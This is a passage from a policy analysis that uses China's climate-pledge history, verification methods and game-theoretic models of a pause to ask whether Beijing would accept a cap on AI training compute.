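Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. In the one study behind that figure, software recognised every data centre above this size and missed all four below it. Satellites would therefore support a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP well, since a hidden site would need about 80,000 H100s to reach that total within a year. They would do very little to support a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand chips could break in a month. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites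 of up to 100,000 chips.

Visiting declared sites also becomes harder as the threshold falls. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though this probably leaves out some Chinese ones. If each inspection team visited one site a week, 27 teams could visit all 1,325 in a year. There are 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, and visiting 30,000 in a year would take 600 teams.

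Human sources could reveal some of what satellites miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and paying the whistleblowers themselves, as the American securities regulator does with 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. Scher also points to arms control, where nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START let each side watch the other with its own satellites and forbade interference. A compute treaty should copy that clause, since otherwise a government could roof over its cooling plants and claim the treaty allowed it.

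### The objection from naval tonnage

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the United States should talk to China but not sign an agreement. It says that a model's parameter count does not track its abilities, and that a research programme that complies with a treaty looks just like one that breaks it. It concludes that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". It gives two historical warnings. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while its former partners had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

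The proposals for a compute cap use chips and FLOP, which can both be counted, rather than parameters. Without any treaty powers, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to named owners outside China. Tonnage, the measure used in the interwar naval treaties, was also imperfect. It reflected little about a ship's guns or crew, and Japan understated the weight of some of its cruisers.

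The historical cases support a narrower conclusion than R Street draws. Japan left openly, so better counting would not have stopped it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it supports the case for inspection more than the case against treaties.

But R Street is right about research. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the algorithmic advances in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors who can count chips would still miss most of the research that lets developers do more with each chip. Each time that research forces the threshold down, hidden sites become harder to find.

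### Self-chosen flexibility under a compute cap

The easier versions of the climate rules would be far too loose for compute. If China could report chip data three years late, as it does with emissions, and its stock doubled every year, the latest figure would show an eighth of the chips it had. If it could leave out sites with less than 0.1 percent of its chips, it could omit one with 1,120 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 26 days. If it could choose to be reviewed remotely, no reviewer would enter its data centers.

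The worst feature to copy would be the ban on questioning a country's claim that it lacks the capacity to report. A weak excuse in climate reporting deprives other governments of some information, but a government that wanted to cheat on a compute cap would use the same excuse to avoid reporting.

Some flexibility would be harmless if the treaty tied it to chip numbers. A country can safely report once a year if it owns or rents too few chips to break the ban within a year. With a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit for annual reporting would be about 79,000 H100s, so nearly every developing country would qualify, but China would not. With a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be 79 H100s, which a university might exceed.

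China could still have a choice of methods, as long as each one revealed the same facts. It might prefer sealed cameras and power meters, combined with short-notice visits, over foreign inspectors who stay all year. China has already accepted a similar arrangement as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections at any site in any member country, with no right of refusal. The precedent is weakened by the fact that no government has ever requested one, and AI data centres hold more valuable secrets than most chemical plants. But the rule applies equally to the United States, so China did not have to accept closer scrutiny than its rival.

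American companies would have to admit inspectors on the same terms, and Washington may dislike that as much as Beijing does. The two governments could use their new dialogue to set up a small trial of whether they would accept such inspections. Each would declare the chips in one commercial data centre and let the other side's engineers count them.

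## Finding domestic support in China

China refused any emissions target in the 1990s, but in 2025 it promised an absolute cut. It changed its position mostly for domestic reasons, and it has seldom promised much more than its planners already expected. A compute cap might have some supporters in China, mainly security officials and perhaps chipmakers. But China currently plans to expand its compute, and a cap would not help any industry grow the way climate policy has helped solar.

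### Six explanations for the climate shift

In 2009 some Chinese officials still thought carbon limits were a trap set by rich countries to hold back China's development. The energy researcher Yang Fuqiang described this attitude to Liu (2021), in *Nine key moments that changed China’s mind about climate change*. That year the economist Hu Angang claimed to be the only Chinese scholar publicly calling for cuts, and a member of China's climate delegation replied that Hu knew too little about history and international politics.

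The table gives a rough judgement of how well six explanations fit the timing of China's main pledges.

| Explanation | 2009: carbon intensity | 2014: peak around 2030 | 2020: carbon neutrality by 2060 | 2025: absolute cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy industries | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Urban air pollution | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Imported fuel | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
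| Slower heavy industry | None | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Planning agencies' control | Strong | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Diplomatic standing | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate |

Clean-energy industries explain China's later pledges much better than its first, in 2009. China had 253 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2020, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2005, so little solar industry served the home market when it made the first pledge. By 2020 China had about a third of the world's renewable capacity, but electric vehicles still made up less than 2 percent of vehicles on its roads.

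The industries are now too big for any Chinese government to ignore. Myllyvirta and Schaepe (2026), in *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth*, estimate that they contributed 15.4 trillion yuan ($2.1 trillion) in 2025, or 11.4 percent of GDP, up from 7.3 percent in 2022. Without them, the economy would have grown by 3.5 percent instead of 5 percent. This broad definition includes railways, nuclear power and electricity grids. Without railways, the share is about 10 percent, and electric vehicles, batteries and solar power alone account for about 7.5 percent of GDP.

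As an explanation, air pollution fits the 2014 pledge best. In January 2013, fine-particle readings in parts of Beijing reached 933, when the World Health Organization's recommended level was 10. Posts on the social media platform Weibo mentioning these particles rose from about 200 in January 2011 to more than three million in January 2013. The government issued a clean-air plan that September, and Xi promised an emissions peak 14 months later. Ma Jun, a Beijing environmentalist, told Liu that fighting smog was China's "strongest motivator" for acting on climate. But the smog came too late to explain 2009, and it is a weaker explanation for 2020 because Beijing's average reading had fallen by half in five years.

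Heavy industry was also slowing by 2014. The economy had grown by less than 8 percent a year for three years, after averaging almost 10 percent since 1978, and steel and cement were close to their peak. This made it easier to promise that emissions would peak. In 2009, by contrast, the government was spending 4 trillion yuan on a stimulus that went largely to heavy industry.

Dependence on imported fuel grew too steadily to explain any one pledge. China bought about half of its oil abroad in 2009, about 60 percent in 2014 and over 70 percent in 2020. Relying on imports is a good reason to build electric cars, but also to keep burning coal, which China mines at home.

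The planning agencies' control helps explain why the early targets were achievable. The five-year plan for 2006–10 already required a 20 percent cut in energy use per unit of GDP, and China nearly achieved it. If the fuel mix stayed the same, another cut of about 25 percent over the following decade would meet the lower end of the 2009 pledge. In 2012 Xie Zhenhua, deputy head of the main planning agency and China's chief climate negotiator, asked the economist Zou Ji to chart how other countries' emissions had risen and then fallen as incomes grew. Zou expected China's emissions to peak at about $14,000 of GDP per head and told Liu that the chart was "the very foundation" of the peaking pledge. If emissions have now peaked, his income forecast was nearly right.

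The planning agency lost responsibility for climate policy to the weaker environment ministry in 2018. Two years later, according to one of Liu's sources, many policymakers wanted to drop carbon targets from the next five-year plan.

Diplomacy best explains the dates of the pledges. China announced its 2009 target a day after the White House announced an American one. The Copenhagen summit then came as a shock, Ma said, because some developing countries no longer saw China as one of them. China made its 2014 pledge in a joint announcement with Obama, who pressed for emissions to peak "by 2030" while Xi insisted on "around 2030". Diplomacy had less influence on China's domestic policy. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, China stayed in but loosened its limits on coal projects.

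Williams concludes in *China's climate change policies*, a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, that energy demand, smog and economic restructuring were the main drivers of these policies and international image a lesser one. That seems right as an explanation of what China promised. Xi's own interest in the environment also mattered, especially in 2020.

### How coal kept its place

Coal provinces and power companies lost some arguments but kept building coal plants. In 2005 ten provinces and cities tried "green GDP", which subtracts environmental damage from economic output. Officials whose careers depended on growth resisted it, and the trial soon stopped. In 2021 central inspectors openly criticised the National Energy Administration for failing to limit coal power.

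China promised to "strictly limit" the growth of coal consumption in 2021–25. Pearls and Irritations' *China’s new climate targets show progress but lack ambition* reports that coal production and imports together rose from about 4,150 million tonnes in 2020 to 5,300 million in 2024, or 28 percent. Some of that coal may have gone into storage, but it is hard to describe this growth as strictly limited. In 2025 the capacity of thermal power stations, most of which burn coal, grew by 6 percent to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026*. New wind and solar projects must also compete with existing coal plants under market rules that partly favour coal.

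Before the latest five-year plan, The Wire China reported that environmental inspectors had shifted their attention from carbon back to ordinary pollution. E3G's *China's 2025 NDC* says that demand from power-intensive technology industries could lock in new coal plants.

China's leaders could therefore support clean industry without forcing coal to shrink, because intensity targets and a distant emissions peak allowed both to grow. A fixed ceiling on chips would make such a compromise much harder, and those who lost out would notice within a year or two.

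### Pledging what the plan expects

China tends to pledge what it already expects to achieve under its own plans, as it did with its first carbon-intensity target. Its 2025 pledge to have 3,600 GW of wind and solar power by 2035 fits this pattern. China had about 1,840 GW at the end of 2025, so it needs to add about 176 GW a year, almost 60 percent less than the 434 GW it added in 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would reach the target in about four years.

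The promise of carbon neutrality by 2060 is an exception. Xie led a study with more than 20 Chinese organisations and gave its findings to the leadership in the summer of 2020. Ma thinks the study mainly contributed a rough cost estimate of 120 trillion yuan over 40 years, or 2 to 3 percent of GDP a year, which leaders thought they could afford. Ma believes no Chinese organisation had thoroughly analysed how to reach the goal. Zou was surprised that Xi went further than the researchers had.

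Xi can evidently overrule cautious planners, but in this case the deadline was 40 years away, and no official in office in 2020 was likely to answer for missing it. A compute cap, by contrast, would take effect within months. Planners can also be wrong about what they will deliver, as they were on coal and carbon intensity.

If the pattern holds for compute, China would readily accept a limit above what its companies expect to build. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP might be such a limit today, and so might a high cap on chips if China's factories produce fewer than expected. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would not be, since DeepSeek-R1's training already exceeded that level.

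### Winners and losers from a cap

Which Chinese groups would gain or lose depends on what the treaty limits.

| Group | Ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | Cap on research's share of compute | Ceiling on total chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Little change | Little change | Lose, unless the ceiling favours Chinese chips |
| Security agencies | Gain oversight | Gain oversight | Gain oversight |
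| AI laboratories | Little change at first | Lose | Lose |
| Cloud companies | Little change | Gain capacity for customers | Lose growth |
| Local governments with data centres | Little change | Little change | Lose |
| National plan for AI across industry | Little change at first | Gains compute, but models improve more slowly | Loses |

Chinese chipmakers would want a ceiling only if it kept out foreign competitors. Under the schedule of ceilings proposed earlier, China would add 3.1 million H100-equivalents in three years. Without a cap, it would add 7.8 million if its stock doubled every year. Chinese-made chips were about 41 percent of shipments in 2025, and 41 percent of 7.8 million is 3.2 million. Chinese chipmakers would therefore need the whole capped market to sell about as much as they would without a cap. They might sell slightly more under the cap, because their chips are weaker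 and so supply less than 41 percent of the new computing power. But reserving the market for them would rule out offering China American chips in return for signing.

Security officials have a better reason to support limits. In July Xi publicly mentioned AI "loss of control", his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. China's national AI safety standards also cover it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. A licence for large training runs would give the security agencies more power over companies. However, the DigiChina analysis expresses doubt that China's leaders share many Western researchers' worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. In Chinese policy "control" can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology, and neither requires a cap. The security agencies would also have to let American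 inspectors into Chinese data centres.

AI laboratories would lose the most from a strict limit. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) in July and must spend it by the end of 2027. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese Company Most Like Anthropic Wants to Move 'Three Mountains'") lists the four priorities of Zhipu's research plan, including safety governance and models that train themselves entirely. In September Zhipu announced that AI had roughly tripled the output of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in under two weeks, according to 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) ("Zhipu's Tang Jie Reveals First Progress on Recursive Self-Improvement"). Even if each chip were only a fifth as fast as an H100, a cluster of that size could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half, though it would need four years to reach 10²⁷.

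Whether cloud companies and model developers would support a limit depends largely on whether it applies to serving customers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that chatbots and other text services earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. A cap on research would not restrict serving customers, but a ceiling on chips would.

Local governments could resist a compute treaty as coal provinces have resisted climate limits. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres to eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which also depend heavily on coal. A chip ceiling would threaten their new industry and the power stations that supply it. Their leaders could resist quietly, by under-reporting chips or approving new sites before a count.

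The national "AI+" plan is probably the largest obstacle to a ceiling. It aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science and other sectors, and the State Council wants more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says AI is "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most. Most of the work under the plan needs compute to run models rather than to train bigger ones, so a training limit would interfere with it much less than a chip ceiling would.

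### What laboratory leaders want

Leaders of Chinese AI labs increasingly say they want AI that can improve itself. A leaked transcript of a May investor meeting showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across fields. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that researchers from leading universities and technology companies have published a five-stage path to self-improving systems.

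They also know there are risks. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that self-improving AI would create new risks for human oversight (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously and superintelligence much less seriously. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American safety work.

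Chinese companies could gain from a compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, because American companies would reach it sooner and Chinese ones could catch up. But the Chinese companies would also have less new American research to learn from. So far, no Chinese laboratory leader is known to have asked for such a deal.

Chinese reactions were hostile when American executives called for a slowdown in September. China's commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay, which also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the companies of trying to protect their market dominance. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls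 to Slow Frontier Research*).

This is close to what Chinese officials thought about carbon limits in 2009, five years before the peaking pledge, so the present refusal need not be permanent. Now, as then, some Chinese experts disagree with the official position. Zeng Yi, who co-led the expert report that applied CBDR to AI, argued for putting safety first in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar warnings from other Chinese experts. Zeng has more allies than Hu Angang had, but Hu's ideas became policy only after smog and slower growth gave the government its own reasons to adopt them.

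### What the public thinks

The Chinese public has shown little demand for a cap. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value, because the state censors criticism and has dismantled the independent groups that could organise it. Company founders also know that the state can punish them. This year the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta.

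Public worry can still influence policy when the government finds it useful or hard to ignore. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss a worker just because AI had taken over the job, and regulators can quickly restrict chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. These measures address harms that people can already see. Beijing residents could also see the 2013 smog and measure it themselves. Outsiders cannot distinguish a dangerous training run from any other, so it would probably take a serious accident to produce similar public pressure.

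### Looking for an industry like solar

Solar companies gained customers each time governments tightened their climate targets. A compute cap would most obviously create demand for equipment to check compliance, such as sealed cameras and power meters. The earlier estimate of its one-off cost was around $340 million, and China's clean-energy industries are worth about 6,000 times that each year.

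Developers of efficient algorithms are the closest match to solar companies, because a cap makes each FLOP more valuable, but their success would weaken the treaty.

Companies that apply AI are more likely to support limits. If a treaty capped research at 15 percent of a company's compute, and the company in Larsen and Dean's example gave the rest of its research compute to customers, the customers' share would rise from 19 to 68 percent. Factories, hospitals and robot makers could then have about three and a half times as much compute without anyone buying more chips. Chinese negotiators could present that as support for the AI+ plan. Robot makers might find the change especially attractive, since China has a strong robotics supply chain and a shortage of advanced chips.

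But the gain would come only once, whereas solar companies could keep growing for decades. Chinese customers also pay little for most AI services, so some of the freed compute might stand idle. And many companies would rather have a better model next year than more access to this year's. This group could make a research cap easier to accept, but it is unlikely to campaign for one.

A drafter should therefore look for a domestic rule before expecting a treaty pledge. China put an energy-saving target in a five-year plan three years before it made its first climate pledge. The equivalent for compute might be a requirement to register large training runs or report how much compute goes to research. Chinese institutes could also estimate what a cap would cost, as Xie's group did for carbon neutrality. That group had at least $5 million from prize money and a foundation grant, less than the price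 of 200 H100s.

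## Testing whether the climate precedent carries over

Most of the differences between carbon and compute give China more reason to ask for easier terms and the United States more reason to refuse them. These differences matter most for a limit on single training runs, because a secret breach could be decisive within months. Unequal limits on chip stocks are more feasible, though how much more depends on how quickly each side could detect cheating.

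### A by-product and a source of power

Carbon dioxide is a by-product. China wanted electricity and steel, and it can now generate much of its electricity without emitting the gas. Compute is different because it produces valuable work directly. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. A national advantage of 9 to 1 would let the United States run roughly nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces.

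A compute cap would therefore deprive China of something it can't replace, which makes China more likely to ask for easier terms and Washington less likely to grant them. Kyoto's exemption let China burn more coal, which brought growth but also smog, while extra compute would have few drawbacks for the country that got it. The American reaction probably matters more than China's request, because Washington would have to agree to any easier terms.

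### Caring who is ahead

In climate talks, governments worry mostly about their own costs. The US Senate's 1997 vote against exempting China was a partial exception, since senators feared losing jobs to countries without emissions targets. In AI, each government also worries about what the other gains, and that can leave no deal that both would accept.

Suppose China gains 5 from easier terms and the United States loses 1. If each country cares only about itself, China can offer a trade concession worth 2 and both come out ahead. Now suppose each country also subtracts w times the other's gain from its own result, or adds w times the other's loss. China then gains 5 + w from the easier terms and the United States loses 1 + 5w. At w = 1 both figures are 6, so no concession can leave both better off.

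Nobody knows the true weight, but it is probably highest for frontier research and lower for chips that serve ordinary customers. This difference makes unequal terms less likely overall, and least likely for training runs.

### Two governments instead of two hundred

China negotiated its climate exemption as part of the G77, whose members wanted the same exemption. A compute treaty could start with two governments and very few companies. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, estimates that there are perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier across both countries.

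A treaty is easier to reach with so few parties, but China is less likely to get lenient terms as a member of a group. It could still negotiate unequal terms for itself, as it did when it joined the WTO and when Xi and Obama announced different climate targets in 2014. It could also bring the coalition back by moving the talks to the UN. If Beijing insists on negotiating a compute limit there, it will probably ask for developing-country terms next.

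### Slow harm and sudden advantage

If China exceeded its promised emissions by a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in one year, the excess would warm the planet by about 0.0005°C, using the central estimate of the UN's climate panel. Other governments would have years to notice and respond. A secret training run could give a country a lead in cyberattacks or weapons research before anyone else knew about the run.

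This makes long delays and late reporting much harder to accept for compute, but it does not rule out every inequality. A country allowed to own more chips for hospitals and factories is a threat only if it can move them to secret research faster than others can react. Whether it can depends on numbers that an economist has tried to model.

### Military use

Arms treaties sometimes set unequal limits, but they tend to favour countries that are already strong. The 1922 naval treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including China, and forbids other members to build nuclear weapons.

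A 1972 arms agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based long-range missiles and the United States 1,054, although the United States had more bombers and warheads. Congress approved it but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked that future treaties not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Because compute has military uses, a higher limit for China would face the same objection in Congress, which makes easier terms for China much less likely.

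China and the United States agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military area where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. In November, AsiaOne reported a broader understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions, which weakens his claim a little. Neither agreement shows that Beijing would accept a cap on compute, because a country can keep a human in charge of every military decision and still build as much compute as it likes.

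### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already discovered. If its own research runs at a steady speed a, the leader stops when the gap is G, and diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up after

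T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Gan's follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress this way, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. (The full model also has compute doubling every six months and AI speeding up research.)

Gan then asks whether both governments would sign and keep a 36-month pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side finds out in time, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. If the probability of timely discovery is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average, so compliance is the better choice when q is above about 32 percent.

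Neither government will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the deal. The faster a follower can catch up, the more monitoring the deal requires. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the deal is worth having only while catching up takes at least 6.9 months. Because chip stocks keep growing during the pause, the catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

Deterrence here only means that cheating brings no net gain on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which few defence ministries would tolerate.

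China would worry about a secret American advance too. Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to such an advance. If that time also shrinks as the leader's compute grows, the deal lasts 12.4 months instead of 18.9. Chinese negotiators could use this result to argue for a ceiling on American chips.

### The assumptions behind 18.9 months

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs without evidence. The lag is reasonable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and McGuire puts the gap at eight. The catch-up time is much less certain. The MIRI drafters guessed around six months, and at that speed Gan's deal would fail on the first day.

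The result is also sensitive to the other inputs:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the deal is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

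With inputs this uncertain, nobody should write "18.9 months" into a treaty.

### What a larger Chinese allowance would do

Gan's figures also give a rough idea of how much China's chip stock could grow without ending a pause. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so each date in the pause corresponds to a particular size of the follower's stock.

| Follower's compute, compared with the start | Months to catch the paused leader | Monitoring needed, compared with the start | Deal worth its cost? |
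|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 12.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 2 times | 10.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 4 times | 8.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 8 times | 7.1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 16 times | 5.7 | 2.1 | No |

Under the schedule of ceilings proposed earlier, China's stock would grow 3.75 times in three years and then stop. On these numbers, China would still need almost nine months to catch up, and that time would not shrink further. Without a ceiling, its stock would be 64 times as large after three years at the same rate of growth. A treaty that gave China a larger percentage increase than the United States could therefore leave Washington safer than a pause with no limit on chips.

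That favourable reading depends on the follower being weak. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. By Parrack's ratio, China has about 11 percent of the leader's compute. Gan also considers stronger followers that copy less but still lag by six months. The first column below shows their research speed converted into compute, using Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the speed.

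| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Months to catch up at the start | Last month in which the deal is worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 7% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 18% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 | Never worth it |
| 100% | 4.4 | Never worth it |

If Chinese researchers get as much from each chip as Americans do, China already falls between the second and third rows. By the end of the schedule, it would have about 42 percent of the current American stock, which is close to the fourth row. Whether the allowance looks safe therefore depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Gan infers that share from the assumed lag and catch-up time instead of measuring it.

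Better monitoring could make up for a larger allowance. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would need a catch-up time of only 3.45 months, and even a follower with equal compute would meet that requirement at the start. A drafter could therefore allow each increase in China's ceiling only after inspectors have shown in trials that they can find a hidden training run within a set number of weeks. China's ceiling would rise in steps, and the United States would not have to rely on an estimate of Chinese research that nobody can check.

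### Would Beijing treat a cap as arms control?

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, says that China would refuse limits on AI compute. At the two governments' 2024 AI dialogue, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire also argues that China's leaders have never had an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first two substantive nuclear agreements within nine months after that crisis.

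Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, heard a similar view in Beijing this year. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he describes telling a Chinese counterpart how the two superpowers built up nuclear coordination after the crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Some American opponents of a treaty believe nearly the reverse. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China strongly favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat while Americans obey the rules. Beijing's response in September is hard to reconcile with that claim. If it wanted to trap the United States in a slowdown, it could have welcomed American executives' calls for one. Instead, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering", according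 to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But Amodei had also asked for continued chip controls on China, so Beijing was rejecting a slowdown combined with those controls, not a slowdown alone.

The best reply to McGuire is that China has accepted arms control before while it was behind the United States. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but a ban on tests applied equally to both and left China with far less test data. But China completed a last series of tests just before signing. The example is therefore much stronger evidence that China would accept a compute limit above what its developers need now than that it would accept one below it.

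McGuire's remedy is "maximum pressure", with chip controls tight enough to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In Gan's example, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time by only 1.3 months. But if the leader expects 60 percent of the power after a race instead of 50, the deal lasts 2.9 months instead of 18.9, because the follower gains less by complying and is more tempted to cheat. Pressure might therefore bring China to negotiate but leave it with too little reason to keep the agreement.

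### Is the language of equity a cover for parity?

Chinese complaints about an AI slowdown often sound as if they come from a competitor rather than a poor country. One analyst told Global Times that the front-runners wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved. On this view, Beijing talks about fairness for developing countries because that attracts more support than a demand to match the United States.

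If China used developing-country status only as a bargaining tool, it would have had little reason to keep that status at the WTO after giving up any new benefits from it. Defenders of the cover theory can answer that China still gains allies by keeping the label and gives up little to do so. American negotiators could test the theory by offering the same limit on training compute for both countries, along with looser chip controls. If China then stopped asking for special terms for itself, it had probably wanted parity.

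### Are the developmental claims sincere?

On this view, China's lower income per head and its long attachment to developing-country status are real reasons for easier terms, and China would raise them again as soon as a draft treaty threatened its growth.

China's claims of developmental need would probably be sincere, but sincerity does not justify every exemption. Lower income and a large population are fair arguments for allowing China more chips to serve users, but not for letting it train a more dangerous model than the United States may. Beijing would also find it awkward to plead need while presenting itself as a supplier of AI to poorer countries. A drafter should expect developmental claims mainly in talks about chip stocks and resist them in talks about training runs.

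### Could shared fear override both?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligent AI. Beall says many of the Chinese officials and advisers who complained about export controls understood this. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) reports that even Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum that development was "paramount", would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. At the same event, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

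If Beijing feared an AI accident, differentiated obligations for training would be much less likely, because an exemption would let Chinese companies cause one. That fear could also make a treaty worth more to both sides. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from savings on development.

So far, though, each government has mostly used the other as a reason not to act. On 8 September, Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House later that month, Xi asked for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's request does not require a cap. Kanchwala adds that Bessent and vice premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up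 meeting on AI risks in Shenzhen. In Gan's example, both countries would gain from a pause, but neither wants to stop alone, so they may keep racing.

A serious accident might change this, as the missile crisis did, but a drafter can't plan on one. Without one, Beijing would probably reject any cap that stopped its companies from carrying out their existing plans, whether it called the cap arms control or an injustice. A common ceiling on training compute would have a better chance if it were set above those plans and came with room for China's chip stock to grow and some relief from export controls. It would slow AI development less than the strictest proposals, but it would give both governments a working inspection system that they could use if they later became more afraid.

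### A checklist for claims based on climate

Anyone who hears that "climate shows what China will do on AI" can ask:

1. Which year is the claim based on? China refused all new commitments in 1995 and promised an absolute cut in 2025.
2. Which compute limit is it about? Climate is a better guide to dividing chip stocks than to limiting single training runs.
3. Do China's planners already expect to stay below the limit? Most of its climate pledges were of that kind.
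4. Would Washington mind China's gain, or only its own cost? Climate bargains worked mainly where the second was true.
5. How many months would other countries have to respond if China cheated? If inspectors need longer than that, climate-style delays and late reports are too risky.
6. What evidence would show that the claim was wrong? If China's acceptance and its refusal would both count in the claim's favour, it predicts nothing.
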